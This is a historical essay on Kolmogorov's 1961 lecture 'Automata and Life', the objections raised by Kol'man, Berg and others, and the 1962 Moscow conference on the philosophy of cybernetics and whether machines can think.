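A state publisher in Tbilisi published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular book on cybernetics and society, which was harder to present as pure science. In a note at the front of the Georgian edition, the publisher introduces Wiener as one of the founders of cybernetics and credits the field with exceptional results, mainly in practical applications such as automatic control and electronic computers. The publisher turns to the book's subject only after this, writing that Wiener "tries" to consider the social consequences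 of cybernetics. The word leaves room for readers to decide that he did not succeed, but this may be reading too much into one verb. A publisher who simply wanted to keep Wiener's social forecasts from Georgian readers could have chosen a different book.

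## Kolmogorov's 1961 lecture "Automata and Life"

On 6 April 1961, Kolmogorov gave a public lecture at Moscow University called "Automata and Life", which had begun as a seminar talk. His theses circulated beforehand on a duplicated sheet, which a bibliography on math.ru dates to 1 March.

Kolmogorov told the audience that he was one of the reckless cyberneticists who saw no limit in principle to what cybernetics could explain about life, including human consciousness. The American translation has "extremely desperate" instead of "reckless", probably because the Russian word can mean either. Tondl reports that the lecture met with both great sympathy and very strong opposition, and that Kolmogorov had earlier been sceptical about cybernetics himself.

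### The letter to Berg

Rychkova wrote her account of the lecture for the popular magazine *Tekhnika–Molodezhi* (Technology for Youth), and it caused alarm before it was printed. Berg, as head of the Council on Cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Its text is unknown, but Pospelov and Fet published Kolmogorov's answer in 2001.

Kolmogorov copied five theses into the letter and enclosed the original sheet. He thought the anxiety about Rychkova's text came from his own claims, not from any fault in her summary. He found nothing "criminal" in the text, although the magazine's editors had vulgarised a few details. He promised to defend the theses in a more serious publication, but that would take time, and he saw no harm in the magazine publishing first. He added that the ideas did not seem new to him and that many people in the country shared them.

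Kolmogorov then offered to give way, but only on the order of publication. He had agreed with the editors that they would listen to Keldysh if Keldysh considered it quite impermissible to print a popular version before a serious one, though he remarked that he could not understand what reasons Keldysh might have. Keldysh, who had become president of the Academy that May, had dismissed comparisons between computers and the brain in 1952, so his consent was not certain. The magazine printed the account in its October and November issues, so Keldysh presumably did not object. The serious article seems never to have followed, since Nauka was still using Rychkova's version in 1968.

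Kolmogorov sent a copy of the letter, with a short note, to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the Council. After posting the letter, he had begun to doubt whether it was wise to include the fourth thesis, in which he wrote that the real successes of cybernetics were much more modest than popular books suggested. He had meant the thesis for discussion among cyberneticists, and for that purpose he stood by it and wanted Lyapunov's opinion.

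The note does not explain what harm the thesis might do. Berg had to win support for cybernetics from the Academy and the government, and an opponent could have used such an admission from the country's most famous mathematician. If that was the worry, Kolmogorov was more nervous about telling officials how little cyberneticists had achieved so far than about telling them that people could create thinking beings.

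### The theses and the criterion

Kolmogorov began with Engels, whose definition of life as the mode of existence of protein bodies was, he wrote, progressive and correct while people knew only the life of the Earth. Now that they were entering space, they might meet "forms of motion of matter" that had the important properties of living and even thinking beings but a different construction. They would need a more general definition of life. (The American translation has "forms of living matter", which would settle in advance whether such things are alive.)

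In the second thesis, Kolmogorov wrote that electronics offered very wide possibilities for modelling life and thought. He added that it mattered little that computers work in discrete steps, because a system of very many simple elements can acquire new qualities.

In his third thesis, Kolmogorov argued that if we define life and the ability to think in purely functional terms, we must admit that people can in principle create living and thinking beings. As an example of such a definition, he suggested that we recognise as thinking any material system with which we can sensibly discuss the problems of modern science or literature.

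In the fourth thesis, Kolmogorov warned about modest results. He ended by saying that progress in understanding or modelling the mind could not diminish the value and beauty of what people create.

The system in the third thesis would have to say something worth hearing about a scientific problem, so small talk would not be enough. Unlike a player in Turing's game, it would not have to pass for a person, and it could announce at the start that it was a machine.

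The criterion can only be a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one. Cats and dogs cannot discuss literature, but Kolmogorov himself said in the lecture that anyone who watches one attentively can understand what it is thinking and what it wants. The word "sensibly" also needs a clearer definition, since a judge who already doubts that machines think may not call anything a machine says sensible.

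He wanted a functional definition for two reasons. The first was that people might meet extraterrestrial life. The novelist Ivan Yefremov held that all perfect things resemble one another, so intelligent beings anywhere would have two eyes and a nose. Kolmogorov saw no reason to believe this, and if he was right, people could not recognise a thinking being by its appearance.

His other reason was solipsism, the view that I can be sure of no mind except my own. Nobody had yet defined "will", "thought" or "emotion" exactly, he said, but it was possible to do so with the strictness of natural science. Unless we accept that, we have no defence against the solipsist. (The American translation must have lost a "not" here, because it says that we are defenceless if we do accept it.)

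He also showed how hard such definitions would be to write. He imagined an observer with no sympathy for people, who watches them as we watch an anthill. The observer might eventually work out what a railway timetable does, because a passenger who loses one misses the train. A concert would be harder to understand. In the evening a crowd gathers in a large room, a few people climb onto a platform and make disordered movements while the rest sit still, and then everyone leaves without discussing anything. A young mathematician suggested another case, in which people receive bottles of liquid and then begin to wave their arms. In both cases, the observer could record every movement and still not know whether the system was working or had broken down. A functional definition therefore has to describe what the behaviour does for the people involved.

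### The argument step by step

Combined with the rest of the lecture, the third thesis gives an argument that one can set out as follows.

1. A material system is thinking if it does what thinking beings do, whatever it is made of, and sensible discussion of science or literature is enough.
2. People can hold such discussions, and a person is a material system of finite complexity.
3. A large enough assembly of discrete elements can do whatever a material system of finite complexity can do.
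4. Nothing in principle prevents people from building such an assembly.
5. Therefore people can in principle create a thinking being.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them. The easiest to reject is the first, which contains the functional definition. Kolmogorov introduced the definition with an "if", so someone like Kol'man could agree that it leads to thinking machines and reject it for that reason. The opponent would then have to explain what else he relies on to decide that a colleague is thinking. He might mention the colleague's brain, but this would not help him decide whether an inhabitant of another planet is thinking.

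Several Soviet philosophers disputed that a person has finite complexity. Tondl cited a book by Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova, who held that the human brain has an infinite number of properties, in practice as well as in principle. Tondl replied that every other material system is inexhaustible in this sense too. If we ask only how a brain can respond to particular situations, we need only a finite number of properties. This is enough for Kolmogorov, because a machine could have a person's ability to discuss a problem without having all the properties of that person's brain.

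The premise about discrete elements has some mathematical support. In the 1950s the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that a network of simple on-off elements can reproduce the behaviour of any automaton with a finite number of states. If such an automaton can match the way a person talks, then some network can too, though the theorem does not show how to find it.

Kolmogorov used the words "in principle" carefully. He claimed that materialism offers no objection to creating highly organised living beings, but said that this was beyond the technology of the day and that it would remain debatable whether people could ever carry out such a programme in practice.

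Today's conversational systems meet Kolmogorov's criterion as he worded it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, some of whom worked for GPT-5's developer, OpenAI, published exchanges in which scientists discussed current research with the system, in fields from mathematics and physics to biology. The exchanges led to four new mathematical results, which the mathematicians checked. The scientists also described mistakes and having to steer the discussion, but Kolmogorov's criterion does not require a partner who is never wrong. Anyone who denies that GPT-5 was thinking now has to reject his definition.

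### What no formal system can answer

In any sufficiently rich formal system, some questions have a definite answer that the system cannot derive. Some people concluded that a machine can only work out the consequences of a formal system, and that only humans can find the right answer. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published what became the best-known version of this argument in 1961, the year of the lecture.

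Like Turing, Kolmogorov replied that people cannot answer every question either. He said the argument relies on an idealised picture of thinking, which one could just as easily use to prove that people cannot think. He joked that to carry out formal calculations without limit, humanity would have to settle among the stars, organise the calculations in infinite space and pass them on to its descendants.

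The joke has a serious point. When mathematicians prove what an algorithm can and cannot do, they allow it unlimited time and paper, which no real machine or person has. The fair comparison is between a real machine and a real person, and the theorems give neither an advantage.

To see from outside a formal system that an unprovable statement is true, a mathematician must know that the system contains no contradiction. A machine given that assumption in a stronger system can prove the statement too, although there will then be another statement it cannot prove.

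### Skiers and nerve cells

Kolmogorov next took up the objection that living things work continuously, while a digital machine works in discrete steps. He thought the objection was strongest for skilled movement. A slalom skier, or an athlete preparing for a triple jump or pole vault, plans the whole movement as one continuous line. Kolmogorov answered that the brain most likely uses a discrete mechanism to produce this sense of a continuous line.

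A calculation, not Kolmogorov's, makes this plausible. Suppose a machine fixes a skier's position a thousand times a second and joins the points with straight lines. At 15 metres a second, the points are 1.5 centimetres apart. On a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the lines depart from the true curve by at most 0.015²/(8 × 10) metres, or about three thousandths of a millimetre, which is far smaller than the error in the skier's muscle control.

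The brain also seems to act partly by chance. Kolmogorov said that engineers can make an automaton act by chance too, but warned them to be careful. They often prepared a long tape of random numbers and reused it for many problems, and such a tape stops being random with continued use. In a game, for example, an opponent who had seen the tape before could predict the machine's moves.

Kolmogorov concluded that living organisms combine discrete with continuous mechanisms, and fixed rules with chance, but that the discrete mechanisms play the main role. He offered little evidence for this last claim. His argument does not depend on this claim, because a discrete machine can approximate a continuous one as closely as the task requires.

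Other sceptics pointed to the number of nerve cells in the cortex, which Tondl put at about 10 billion, far more than the number of elements in any computer. Kolmogorov replied that consciousness depends on large groups of cells and that nobody can imagine a theorem stored in a single cell made specially for it. He added that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. He said a slalom skier takes in and processes more in 10 seconds than a mathematician does in 40 seconds of intense work. He inferred that modelling conscious life would take far fewer elements than modelling the whole brain.

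The inference is weak because we cannot judge how complicated a person is from the small amount of information a telephone line carries each second. A mathematician may attend to one idea at a time while a great deal of memory and unconscious work determines which idea comes to mind. Later experience also counts against Kolmogorov. OpenAI's GPT-3, a program released in 2020 that wrote fluent but often unreliable text, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, although this does not prove that so many were necessary.

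Tondl thought reliability was a more serious difficulty than size. Suppose each element works for 100,000 hours on average, or about eleven years. In a machine with 10 billion elements, about 28 will fail every second. Von Neumann had studied how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, and the simplest method is to do everything three times and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong once in a hundred times, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

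3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

provided that the device that counts the votes does not fail. The price is a machine more than three times as large. Tondl concluded that brains and machines differ in reliability by degree, since even the best-educated brain can fail.

### Where purposes come from

Cyberneticists usually described their subject as the study of control systems and said the main property of these systems was that they have a purpose. Kolmogorov thought this was true of systems that resemble us but too narrow for anyone who wanted to know how such systems arose. Ordinary causes must at some point have produced things that we can reasonably describe as acting for a purpose, and he thought cyberneticists should explain how this happened rather than leave it to another science.

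Kolmogorov did not expect to find a sharp boundary. Acting purposefully usually means, for instance, protecting oneself from harm or helping oneself reproduce. A seed crystal in a suitable medium grows and extends its own pattern, yet it has no discernible separate organs. He called it an intermediate form and thought such forms were bound to exist.

The mechanism of heredity also seems to have the purposes of reproducing the parent's form and leaving room for variation and improvement. Kolmogorov asked who could have set these purposes, if not the system itself, which develops by eliminating unsuccessful copies and multiplying better ones.

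Selection can produce this effect without anybody intending it. Suppose two strains of a simple organism begin equal in number, and each organism leaves two offspring and dies. Half the offspring survive in one strain and 55 per cent in the other. The first strain stays the same size, while the second grows by a tenth each generation and outnumbers the first by more than 100 to 1 after 50 generations. An observer might say the organisms had been trying to protect themselves better, though none of them had any such plan.

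This gave Kolmogorov an answer to Andryushchenko, who had written the year before that a toy avoids obstacles only because its designer wanted it to. If machines copied themselves with small variations and competed for parts, their descendants might avoid obstacles because machines that hit obstacles had left fewer copies, not because the designer had chosen that aim. Kolmogorov noted that aims change during evolution and that people who imitate life with automata have to allow for this. His account works best for aims that help a system survive or reproduce, and it is less clear how to extend it to other aims, such as the wish to prove a theorem.

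The same idea appears on a larger scale in "Towards the Foundations of Cybernetics", an outline from his papers that a later commentary on the letter to Berg reproduces. The outline starts with things that merely last, such as a crystal lattice or a storm that keeps its form while air and energy pass through it. Growth and reproduction come next, followed by organs that store and process information. The last part lists ways systems improve, from Darwinian selection and learning by trial to writing their own programs. At the end, under systems that create other systems, Kolmogorov wrote "social contract" and "artificial living beings".

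### How many is very many?

Kolmogorov wanted to know how large a number has to be before it makes a qualitative difference to what people or machines can do. He divided numbers into four classes, with boundaries he said were accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Kolmogorov called a number small if we can go through every arrangement of that many elements, and medium if we can go through the elements one at a time but not all their arrangements. A number is large if there are too many elements to go through, but we can still give each one its own name. Numbers too large for any system of names are very large, and he said he would not need them.

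Kolmogorov explained small numbers with a lamp and three switches that each point left or right. The switches have 2³ = 8 possible positions. An electrician can make the lamp on or off in each position, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to wire it. A patient reader can write them all out, so 3 is a small number. With five switches there are 2⁵ = 32 positions and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 ways to wire the lamp. Writing them down at one a second would take about 136 years, so 5 is no longer small.

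To explain medium numbers, he used a room of 1,000 people. A visitor can shake hands with each of them, but cannot deal separately with every group they might form. Large numbers are like the stars in a catalogue, where an astronomer can look up any one of them without having counted them all. He then gave these values:

| Class | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
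| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10^(10¹⁰) |

The values for large numbers make sense if names are strings of digits. A person can write a name of 100 digits, which is enough to label 10¹⁰⁰ things, and a machine can store a name of 10¹⁰ digits. Kolmogorov's small number for the machine is too generous by the lamp test. A machine that can go through 10¹⁰ cases can go through all the wirings for five switches, but six switches have 2⁶⁴ wirings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The machine would have to be nearly two billion times faster to handle six.

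With ten switches there are about 10³⁰⁸ wirings. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tried a billion wirings a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tried fewer than 10¹⁰⁷. Kolmogorov concluded that a problem nobody can solve without going through a large number of cases will remain beyond machines, however far technology and culture develop. He pointed out that he had reached this conclusion without using the idea of infinity.

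This rules out exhaustive search as a general route to intelligence for people as much as for machines, so it does not show that people have a power machines lack. It also does not show that any particular problem needs such a search. Suppose someone wants to wire ten switches so that moving any one of them always changes the lamp. He can avoid checking 10³⁰⁸ wirings by noticing that the lamp should be on whenever an odd number of switches point right.

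Kolmogorov therefore told cyberneticists to look for problems that people can state and solve without a large search, because those are the ones they could realistically hope to solve. In the early 1970s his student Leonid Levin, independently of the American Stephen Cook, precisely formulated the question of when a search has a shortcut, which became known as the P versus NP problem.

The classification also helps defend his criterion of thinking. The American philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. He argued that it would talk well but have the intelligence of a toaster. By Kolmogorov's reckoning, nobody could build it. If a speaker can choose among only 100 suitable words at each point, there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words. Any real machine that talks sensibly for that long must work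 out what to say without storing every conversation. Block could reply that a definition of thinking should hold for imaginary machines as well, but people judging real machines can set his example aside.

Kolmogorov thought some people saw a conflict between digital mechanisms and dialectics because they were used to finding dialectics only where there was infinity. He concluded that the dialectics of large numbers is what matters in the study of life.

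### Between the reflex and the syllogism

Kolmogorov admitted that cyberneticists had studied conditioned reflexes and formal logic, at the two ends of mental life, but had hardly touched the enormous space between them. The mathematical theory of learning dealt with very simple schemes, which were only a first step even towards understanding reflexes. Computers had been a great success in formal logic.

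Kolmogorov gave language as an example. Everyone can recognise a grammatical sentence, he said, but nobody could adequately pass this knowledge on to a machine. He suggested that faultless machine translation was perhaps possible at the time only from or into Latin, because its grammar is complete and unambiguous enough.

Kolmogorov suspected that formal logic had come late in human history. In his account, people first used words as signals that called up images and prompted action. They clearly understood that a word can also stand for a concept only comparatively recently, in ancient Greece. He recommended that mathematicians study the earlier way of thinking. If he was right about the history, engineers had started with a skill that people acquired late, which may be one reason they learned so little about the rest of the mind from their early success in logic.

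Mathematicians do not work by formal logic alone either. In Kolmogorov's description, a mathematician first wants to look into some question. He then forms a rough picture of what he hopes to find and how, though no one knows where this picture comes from. Only then does he switch on his internal "adding machine" and reason formally. Kolmogorov suggested building a machine to help at the earlier stage, though he could not yet say how to make one. It would complete the vague sketches and half-written formulas that mathematicians produce as they search, or turn rough drafts into pictures of figures in many dimensions.

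Kolmogorov was harder on enthusiasts who ignored what other sciences already knew. At a meeting in the Moscow House of Writers, a speaker had announced a new kind of medicine that belonged to specialists in automatic control. The speaker argued that cyclic processes were the main thing in the body, and that since control engineers already had the differential equations for these, the country should move medical training to engineering colleges and mathematics faculties. Kolmogorov allowed that such specialists might contribute to particular problems, but said they would first have to master medicine, which was one of the oldest sciences.

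### "Materialism is wonderful!"

In the closing section of the version printed by Berg and colleagues, Kolmogorov discussed people who disliked cybernetics for moral reasons. He thought they did not want to admit that a human being is a material system of finite complexity and very limited perfection, and can therefore be imitated. Even those who accepted this idea found it repulsive that someone might "encode" a person and send him elsewhere by telegraph, a possibility Wiener had discussed in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

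Others feared that a complete explanation of why some beings want a certain kind of music and others don't might reveal no good reason to call that music nobler than any other arrangement of sounds.

Kolmogorov answered that only half-knowledge makes self-understanding seem degrading. He said that people who understood the scale of their abilities, and felt supported by an enduring human culture, would be filled with admiration. He had said that his last thesis amounted to putting the slogan "Materialism is wonderful!" over the whole lecture.

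This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks that explaining creative work would make it worthless, since knowing why Pushkin moved a word in a line does not spoil the line. The answer is little comfort to someone who worries about the telegraph. If the machine at the other end builds an exact copy while the original stays at home, we cannot use materialism to decide which of them, if either, has travelled.

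Kolmogorov wanted people to stop fearing machines that imitate them and instead feel satisfied that they could create such complex and wonderful things, when not very long ago they had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible. The example partly undercuts his point, because arithmetic stopped seeming lofty once schoolchildren could do it. But it remained just as useful, and people don't feel diminished now because a machine can add.

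## Objections to Kolmogorov and the 1962 Moscow conference

Kolmogorov had warned Berg that his theses would cause a great deal of argument, and they did. In February 1962 *Tekhnika–Molodezhi*, the magazine that had printed the popular account of his lecture, ran a reply by the academician Ivan Artobolevsky and A. E. Kobrinsky. Berg and colleagues printed a longer reply by Kol'man, "Once More on a Sense of Proportion", directly after the lecture. The American translation, "a Sense of Size", loses a possible pun. The Russian *mera* means proportion and also names Hegel's category of measure, which connects quantity with quality, a connection Kol'man thought cyberneticists were forgetting.

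### Where machines come from

Kol'man began with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French physician who wrote *Man a Machine*. He thought La Mettrie was right that nothing happens in the mind without something happening in the body, but wrong to conclude that a person differs from a lifeless mechanism only in being more complex. This criticism does not apply to Kolmogorov, who had written in his second thesis that a system of very many simple elements can acquire new qualities, though he and Kol'man disagreed about which systems can do so.

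Kol'man next accused his opponents of leaving out history. He wrote that machines are products of social labour, while people are products of natural evolution. He argued that the two consist of different materials and developed over incomparable periods of time. He concluded that it was wrong to erase the difference between the natural and the artificial.

Kolmogorov could have answered that a thing's history does not determine what it can do. Factory-made vitamin C, for example, prevents scurvy as well as vitamin C from an orange. Engels had expected artificial protein to show signs of life, although it would be a product of labour, as a machine is. Kol'man also drew the contrast more sharply than his own philosophy allowed. The preface he signed with Berg and Pekelis describes the human brain as a product of social labour as well as of evolution.

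Part of the point still holds. When two things have such different histories, similarity in one respect is weak evidence of similarity in others. If a chimpanzee and a person both solve a puzzle, we can guess that they did it in related ways because their species are related, but we have no such reason to guess this about a computer.

### Dogs, chairs and definitions

Kolmogorov had complained about people who avoid asking whether machines could reproduce themselves by defining a machine as merely an artificial creation of man. Kol'man agreed, and thought that only vitalists, who explain life by a special force, and narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics used such definitions. But he also objected to stretching definitions at will. Dogs and chairs are both "four-legged", he argued, and workers and capitalists are both "producers", so anyone free to choose the definition can erase any difference.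 One could even call the universe a clock and then ask who the clockmaker was.

This is a good rule, but Kolmogorov had not broken it. Someone who groups dogs with chairs has picked one feature and ignored how they behave. A functional definition would separate them, because only the dog responds when called. To show that Kolmogorov's criterion was arbitrary, Kol'man needed an example of something that can sensibly discuss modern science but is as different from a thinker as a chair is from a dog, and he did not offer one.

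The definitions he cited were less help than he supposed. He wrote that physiologists, psychologists and philosophers had defined thought long ago, for example as the indirect, abstract and generalised reflection of objective reality, or as the highest product of the brain. The definition that mentions the brain rules out thinking machines by stipulation, and the other excludes nothing until someone explains what counts as reflection. Tondl regarded such definitions as a first approximation, which separates thought from sensation and perception but leaves the essential word undefined.

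Tondl also had doubts about Kolmogorov's side of this argument. Kolmogorov expected scientists to define "will", "thought" and "emotion" exactly, but Tondl pointed out that they might drop some of these words instead. Chemists never exactly defined phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off, because it did not exist. A word like "emotion" might turn out to cover several unrelated processes that seem to belong together only because we experience them together. Then the question of whether a machine has emotions would have no single answer. Wiener was more dismissive. He compared the whole matter to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked, and advised scientists to avoid words such as "life" and "soul".

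Kol'man was least consistent about life. He defined it by functions such as growth and self-reproduction, but denied that a device that modelled them would be alive. Kolmogorov could have asked what such a device lacked, since it would meet Kol'man's definition if it really grew and reproduced. A device that only depicted growth would not be performing these functions.

Kol'man also considered machines that engineers might one day make out of protein or living cells. He said that these would differ fundamentally from the computers under debate, but not that they would be lifeless. The preface goes further, stating that if scientists ever grow artificial organisms with some kind of mental life, there would be hardly any reason to call them machines. By this usage, no machine could ever think, because one that did would no longer be called a machine. This settles the question by definition,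 just as the narrow definitions that Kol'man had condemned would.

### The designer and the interpreter

Kol'man admitted that machines might come to reproduce and improve themselves, but argued that they would have these properties only because a designer had planned them. He quoted the end of Kolmogorov's 1958 encyclopedia article on cybernetics, where Kolmogorov had written that all machines, even the most complex, perform only auxiliary operations for purposes that people have set. Kol'man wrote that these words were as valid as ever.

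The objection was fair. Kolmogorov could answer that the article described the machines of 1958, or that he had changed his mind. He had also explained in the lecture how selection can produce purposes that no designer chose. Self-copying machines would not exist without an engineer, but after thousands of generations the engineer might have no idea what purposes the latest ones had. Kol'man could reply that the whole process was still the engineer's plan, but if he would say this whatever the machines did, we can't learn anything from his claim about what machines can do.

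Kol'man wrote that no machine set itself problems its constructors had not posed. This was sound as a description of existing machines, and Kolmogorov did not name a counterexample. Others at the 1962 conference, including Glushkov, who argued against the physiologist Petr Anokhin, thought that machines already set themselves such problems in a limited way.

A few pages later, Kol'man also argued that automata only carry out physical actions and that a person must always interpret what they do. Without that interpretation, he wrote, there would be movements and currents but no ideas.

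This is plainly true of some devices. The shadow on a sundial tells the time only to somebody who can read it. A thermostat is a harder case, since it keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not anyone interprets it. Kolmogorov could also have pointed out that nerve cells, too, carry out only physical actions, and that a materialist cannot put a second person inside the skull to interpret them. The argument therefore raises the real problem of how any physical process comes to be about something, but this problem applies to brains as much as to machines, and neither man had a solution.

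Kol'man added that a tremendous part of what the brain does cannot be described formally, and so nobody can transfer it to a machine. He then took most of this back, writing that people might one day succeed in describing sensation, emotion, will and temperament, in which case there would be no fundamental obstacle to reproducing them in a machine. He did not dispute that this was a legitimate assumption, and asked only that everyone understand it as a hypothesis far from reality.

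Kolmogorov had already come close to meeting that request in his fourth thesis, about the modest successes of cybernetics. Kirtchik quotes another remark of his on whether machines can think: "In practice, I am a big sceptic." He added that it was wrong to hide behind the claim that a machine contains no dialectic. Kolmogorov and Kol'man therefore disagreed less about what people could in principle build than the heading of Kol'man's article suggests.

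### Can mould think?

Kolmogorov had used the mould in that heading as an example of what an intelligent being from another planet might look like. Kol'man agreed that it was naive to expect such beings to have two eyes and a nose, and thought it just as naive to expect them to have minds like ours.

Kol'man asked readers to imagine liquid creatures in a liquid world in the Andromeda nebula. With nothing solid around them, they would have no geometry of distances and no arithmetic in our sense. People had once proposed lighting up a huge diagram of Pythagoras' theorem on the plains of Siberia to show Martians that there were thinking beings on Earth. The creatures in Andromeda would not understand such a diagram. Kol'man wrote that crediting them with thoughts and emotions would be like saying that opposite electric charges attract each other out of love.

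The comparison with electric charges fails because he had already described his highly organised aliens as able to transform their surroundings, create their own technology and, through this "labour", develop their capacity for reflection to an extremely high degree. That is not far from thinking by the definition of thought he had quoted. Electric charges do none of this, and Kolmogorov's criterion does not apply to them either.

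The example does show a limit to the criterion, because we can discuss science with someone only if we have some concepts in common. If we met the creatures from Andromeda and could not exchange any ideas with them, we would not know whether they were thinking. Kolmogorov could accept this, since he did not require every thinking being to pass. But he had hoped that a functional definition would help people recognise minds that look nothing like ours, and a test by conversation would fail for the strangest of them.

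### Hammers and fists

Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky agreed with Kolmogorov that future automata would be able to do more and more. But according to Tondl, they objected that automata would become less like people as they improved. They argued that the deeper people look into themselves, the more they find that they don't know. They also argued that as people put more human abilities into automata, they see more precisely how the automata differ from them, and these differences turn out to be more important.

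Tondl illustrates this with the history of tools. A stone hammer is roughly a copy of a clenched fist. A steam hammer does the same work far better and looks much less like a fist. Jets look less like birds than the first aeroplanes did, and engines replaced horses without copying their legs. If the same holds for mental work, a machine that could solve every problem a mathematician can would do so in a way no mathematician would recognise.

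Tondl found this very persuasive but did not think it refuted Kolmogorov, because by a property Kolmogorov meant what a system does, while his critics meant what it consists of and how it works. An artificial kidney does not look like a kidney, but for a surgeon it has the relevant property if it can take over a kidney's work during an operation with as little risk as possible. Which meaning matters more depends on what we want to know, and Tondl did not believe that anyone could always ignore the material.

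The objection therefore does not refute Kolmogorov's conclusion for anyone who accepts his functional definition. It is also a useful warning to researchers who hoped to learn about people by building machines. If engineers find a better method than the brain's, they may learn little about the brain from it.

The biologist K. Trincher, who wrote the next article in the 1968 collection, argued from thermodynamics that a machine loses some of its structure whenever it runs and must eventually fall apart, while living things repair themselves and grow more complex over the generations. He inferred that no machine can fully model living things. But he was comparing a single machine with a population of organisms, and a single animal also wears out. The fair comparison is with machines that build their successors, which Kolmogorov had asked about.

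### Berg's "never"

Berg was blunter than any of these critics. In 1962 he wrote that machines do not think and never will, and that only "combinations of living nerve cells that form the human brain" can think. A later commentary on Kolmogorov's letter to Berg, which Pospelov and Fet had published, compares this statement with the lecture of the year before. It also presents as revealing the arrangement of *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, a 1963 volume that Berg and Kol'man edited for Nauka. The book opens with the theses of "Automata and Life" and closes with Berg's article "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism".

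Berg was the chief patron of cybernetics, yet he set a permanent limit to what its machines could do. He left no explanation that settles why, but he had practical reasons. He needed the Party and the ministries to support the Council's work, and he asked for that support on the ground that computers were useful. When he opened the 1962 conference, according to Semkov, he emphasised the importance that the Party Programme gave to cybernetics in industry, research, design, planning, accounting and management. None of these requires a machine that thinks. A computer can work out a production plan faster than clerks can, whether or not this counts as thinking. The claim that it might one day become a thinking being would have added nothing to Berg's case and would have given his opponents something to attack.

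He probably also believed what he wrote. Kirtchik thinks the Soviet refusal to say that computers think was more than a leftover of the early 1950s campaign. She cites a passage in the 1963 volume on the view that people create computers, which then work strictly by the rules of mathematics and logic. An engineer who had spent his life making equipment do what he wanted might well see a computer this way.

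Berg put Kolmogorov at the front of the book and did not use his position to silence the other view. But Berg's own statement is weak as an argument, because he gave no reason why only nerve cells should be able to think, or why they have to be human. Kolmogorov, by contrast, thought that anyone who watched a dog attentively could tell what it was thinking. By 1968 Berg had signed the more careful statement that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible.

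### The conference

The two sides met at a conference on the philosophical questions of cybernetics. The Academy's councils on cybernetics and on the philosophy of natural science organised it with the Party committee of the Academy's Presidium. More than 1,000 people came, over 200 of them from outside Moscow. The participants included mathematicians, philosophers, engineers, biologists, doctors, linguists and economists.

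The American translation of Semkov's report in the Academy's journal dates the conference to 1–2 July 1962, while the CIA, which also drew on two other Soviet accounts, dates it to June. The Russian words for "June" and "July" differ by a single letter and are easily confused. The conference most likely met on 1–2 June, a Friday and Saturday, since 1 July was a Sunday and people in the Soviet Union still worked on Saturdays.

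In one of the ten main reports, the logician Andrei Markov proposed a definition of cybernetics that used neither "control" nor "information". He described a system as a set of nodes, each with a finite number of states, in which the states of some nodes at one clock tick cause the states of others at the next. Cybernetics would study such systems up to isomorphism, treating two systems as the same if their nodes and causal links correspond exactly. A lamp that lights only when two switches are closed is then the same system as a nerve cell that fires only when two neighbours have fired. Markov did not claim that his definition covered everything people called cybernetics.

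Markov's definition suited Kolmogorov because it excludes from the start what a system is made of. It doesn't prove Kolmogorov right, since Markov's opponents could say that the definition leaves out whatever makes a nerve cell part of a mind.

Several reports dealt with people. The psychologists Aleksei Leontiev and E. P. Krinchik spoke about how humans process information, and E. N. Sokolov about modelling the nervous system's response to a stimulus. A. A. Feldbaum compared learning in people and in automata, and Lev Landa wanted to use cybernetics to make teaching more rational. The philosopher I. B. Novik proposed treating information as ordered reflection, "reflection" being Lenin's term for a property akin to sensation that he suggested all matter has. Novik believed this gave an objective standard for comparing a brain with a machine. If it did, people could test whether a machine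 met Kol'man's definition of thought as a kind of reflection, and one might.

According to the CIA, the liveliest discussion was about the question "can a machine think?", a formula that one Soviet account called convenient but not entirely correct. Participants split it into three questions. They largely agreed that models can reproduce complex intellectual activity, since some already did. They disagreed more about whether a machine could surpass people, and most about whether it could be conscious.

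### A model of a thinking being

In 1961 Kolmogorov had proposed a test of behaviour, based on whether we can sensibly discuss science or literature with the system. In his report "Life and Thought from the Point of View of Cybernetics", he argued from what it means to model something. He said that modelling the organisation of a material system means building a new system out of other material elements, with the same organisation in its essential features. He concluded that a sufficiently complete model of a living being is rightly called a living being, and that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is a thinking being.

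This version answers one objection better than the lecture did. Andryushchenko had argued that a machine's results do not prove that it thinks, because bees and mathematicians can reach the same result by different means. But a machine that reproduced a thinker's organisation would have more in common with the thinker than just the results.

The argument depends on the meaning of "sufficiently complete" and "essential". An electrical circuit can obey the same equation as a car's suspension, but it is an incomplete model because it can't hold up the car, which is an essential part of what a suspension does. To apply this to thinking, we have to know which features of a thinker are essential. Kolmogorov argued that definitions of life and thought should not include arbitrary assumptions about the underlying physical processes. His opponents did not think the assumptions were arbitrary. Andryushchenko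 considered metabolism essential, while others considered life in society essential.

Kolmogorov also described work with Yuri Ofman, of the Academy's Steklov Mathematical Institute, on automata with a fixed number of simple elements and fixed connections. They held that such an automaton can simulate a growing system, even though its own structure does not change. An embryo, for example, adds cells, and a system that builds itself can attach new elements and change its own structure. They also investigated whether there is a universal automaton, a single fixed construction that can follow the development of any growing system until that system exceeds a given number of elements.

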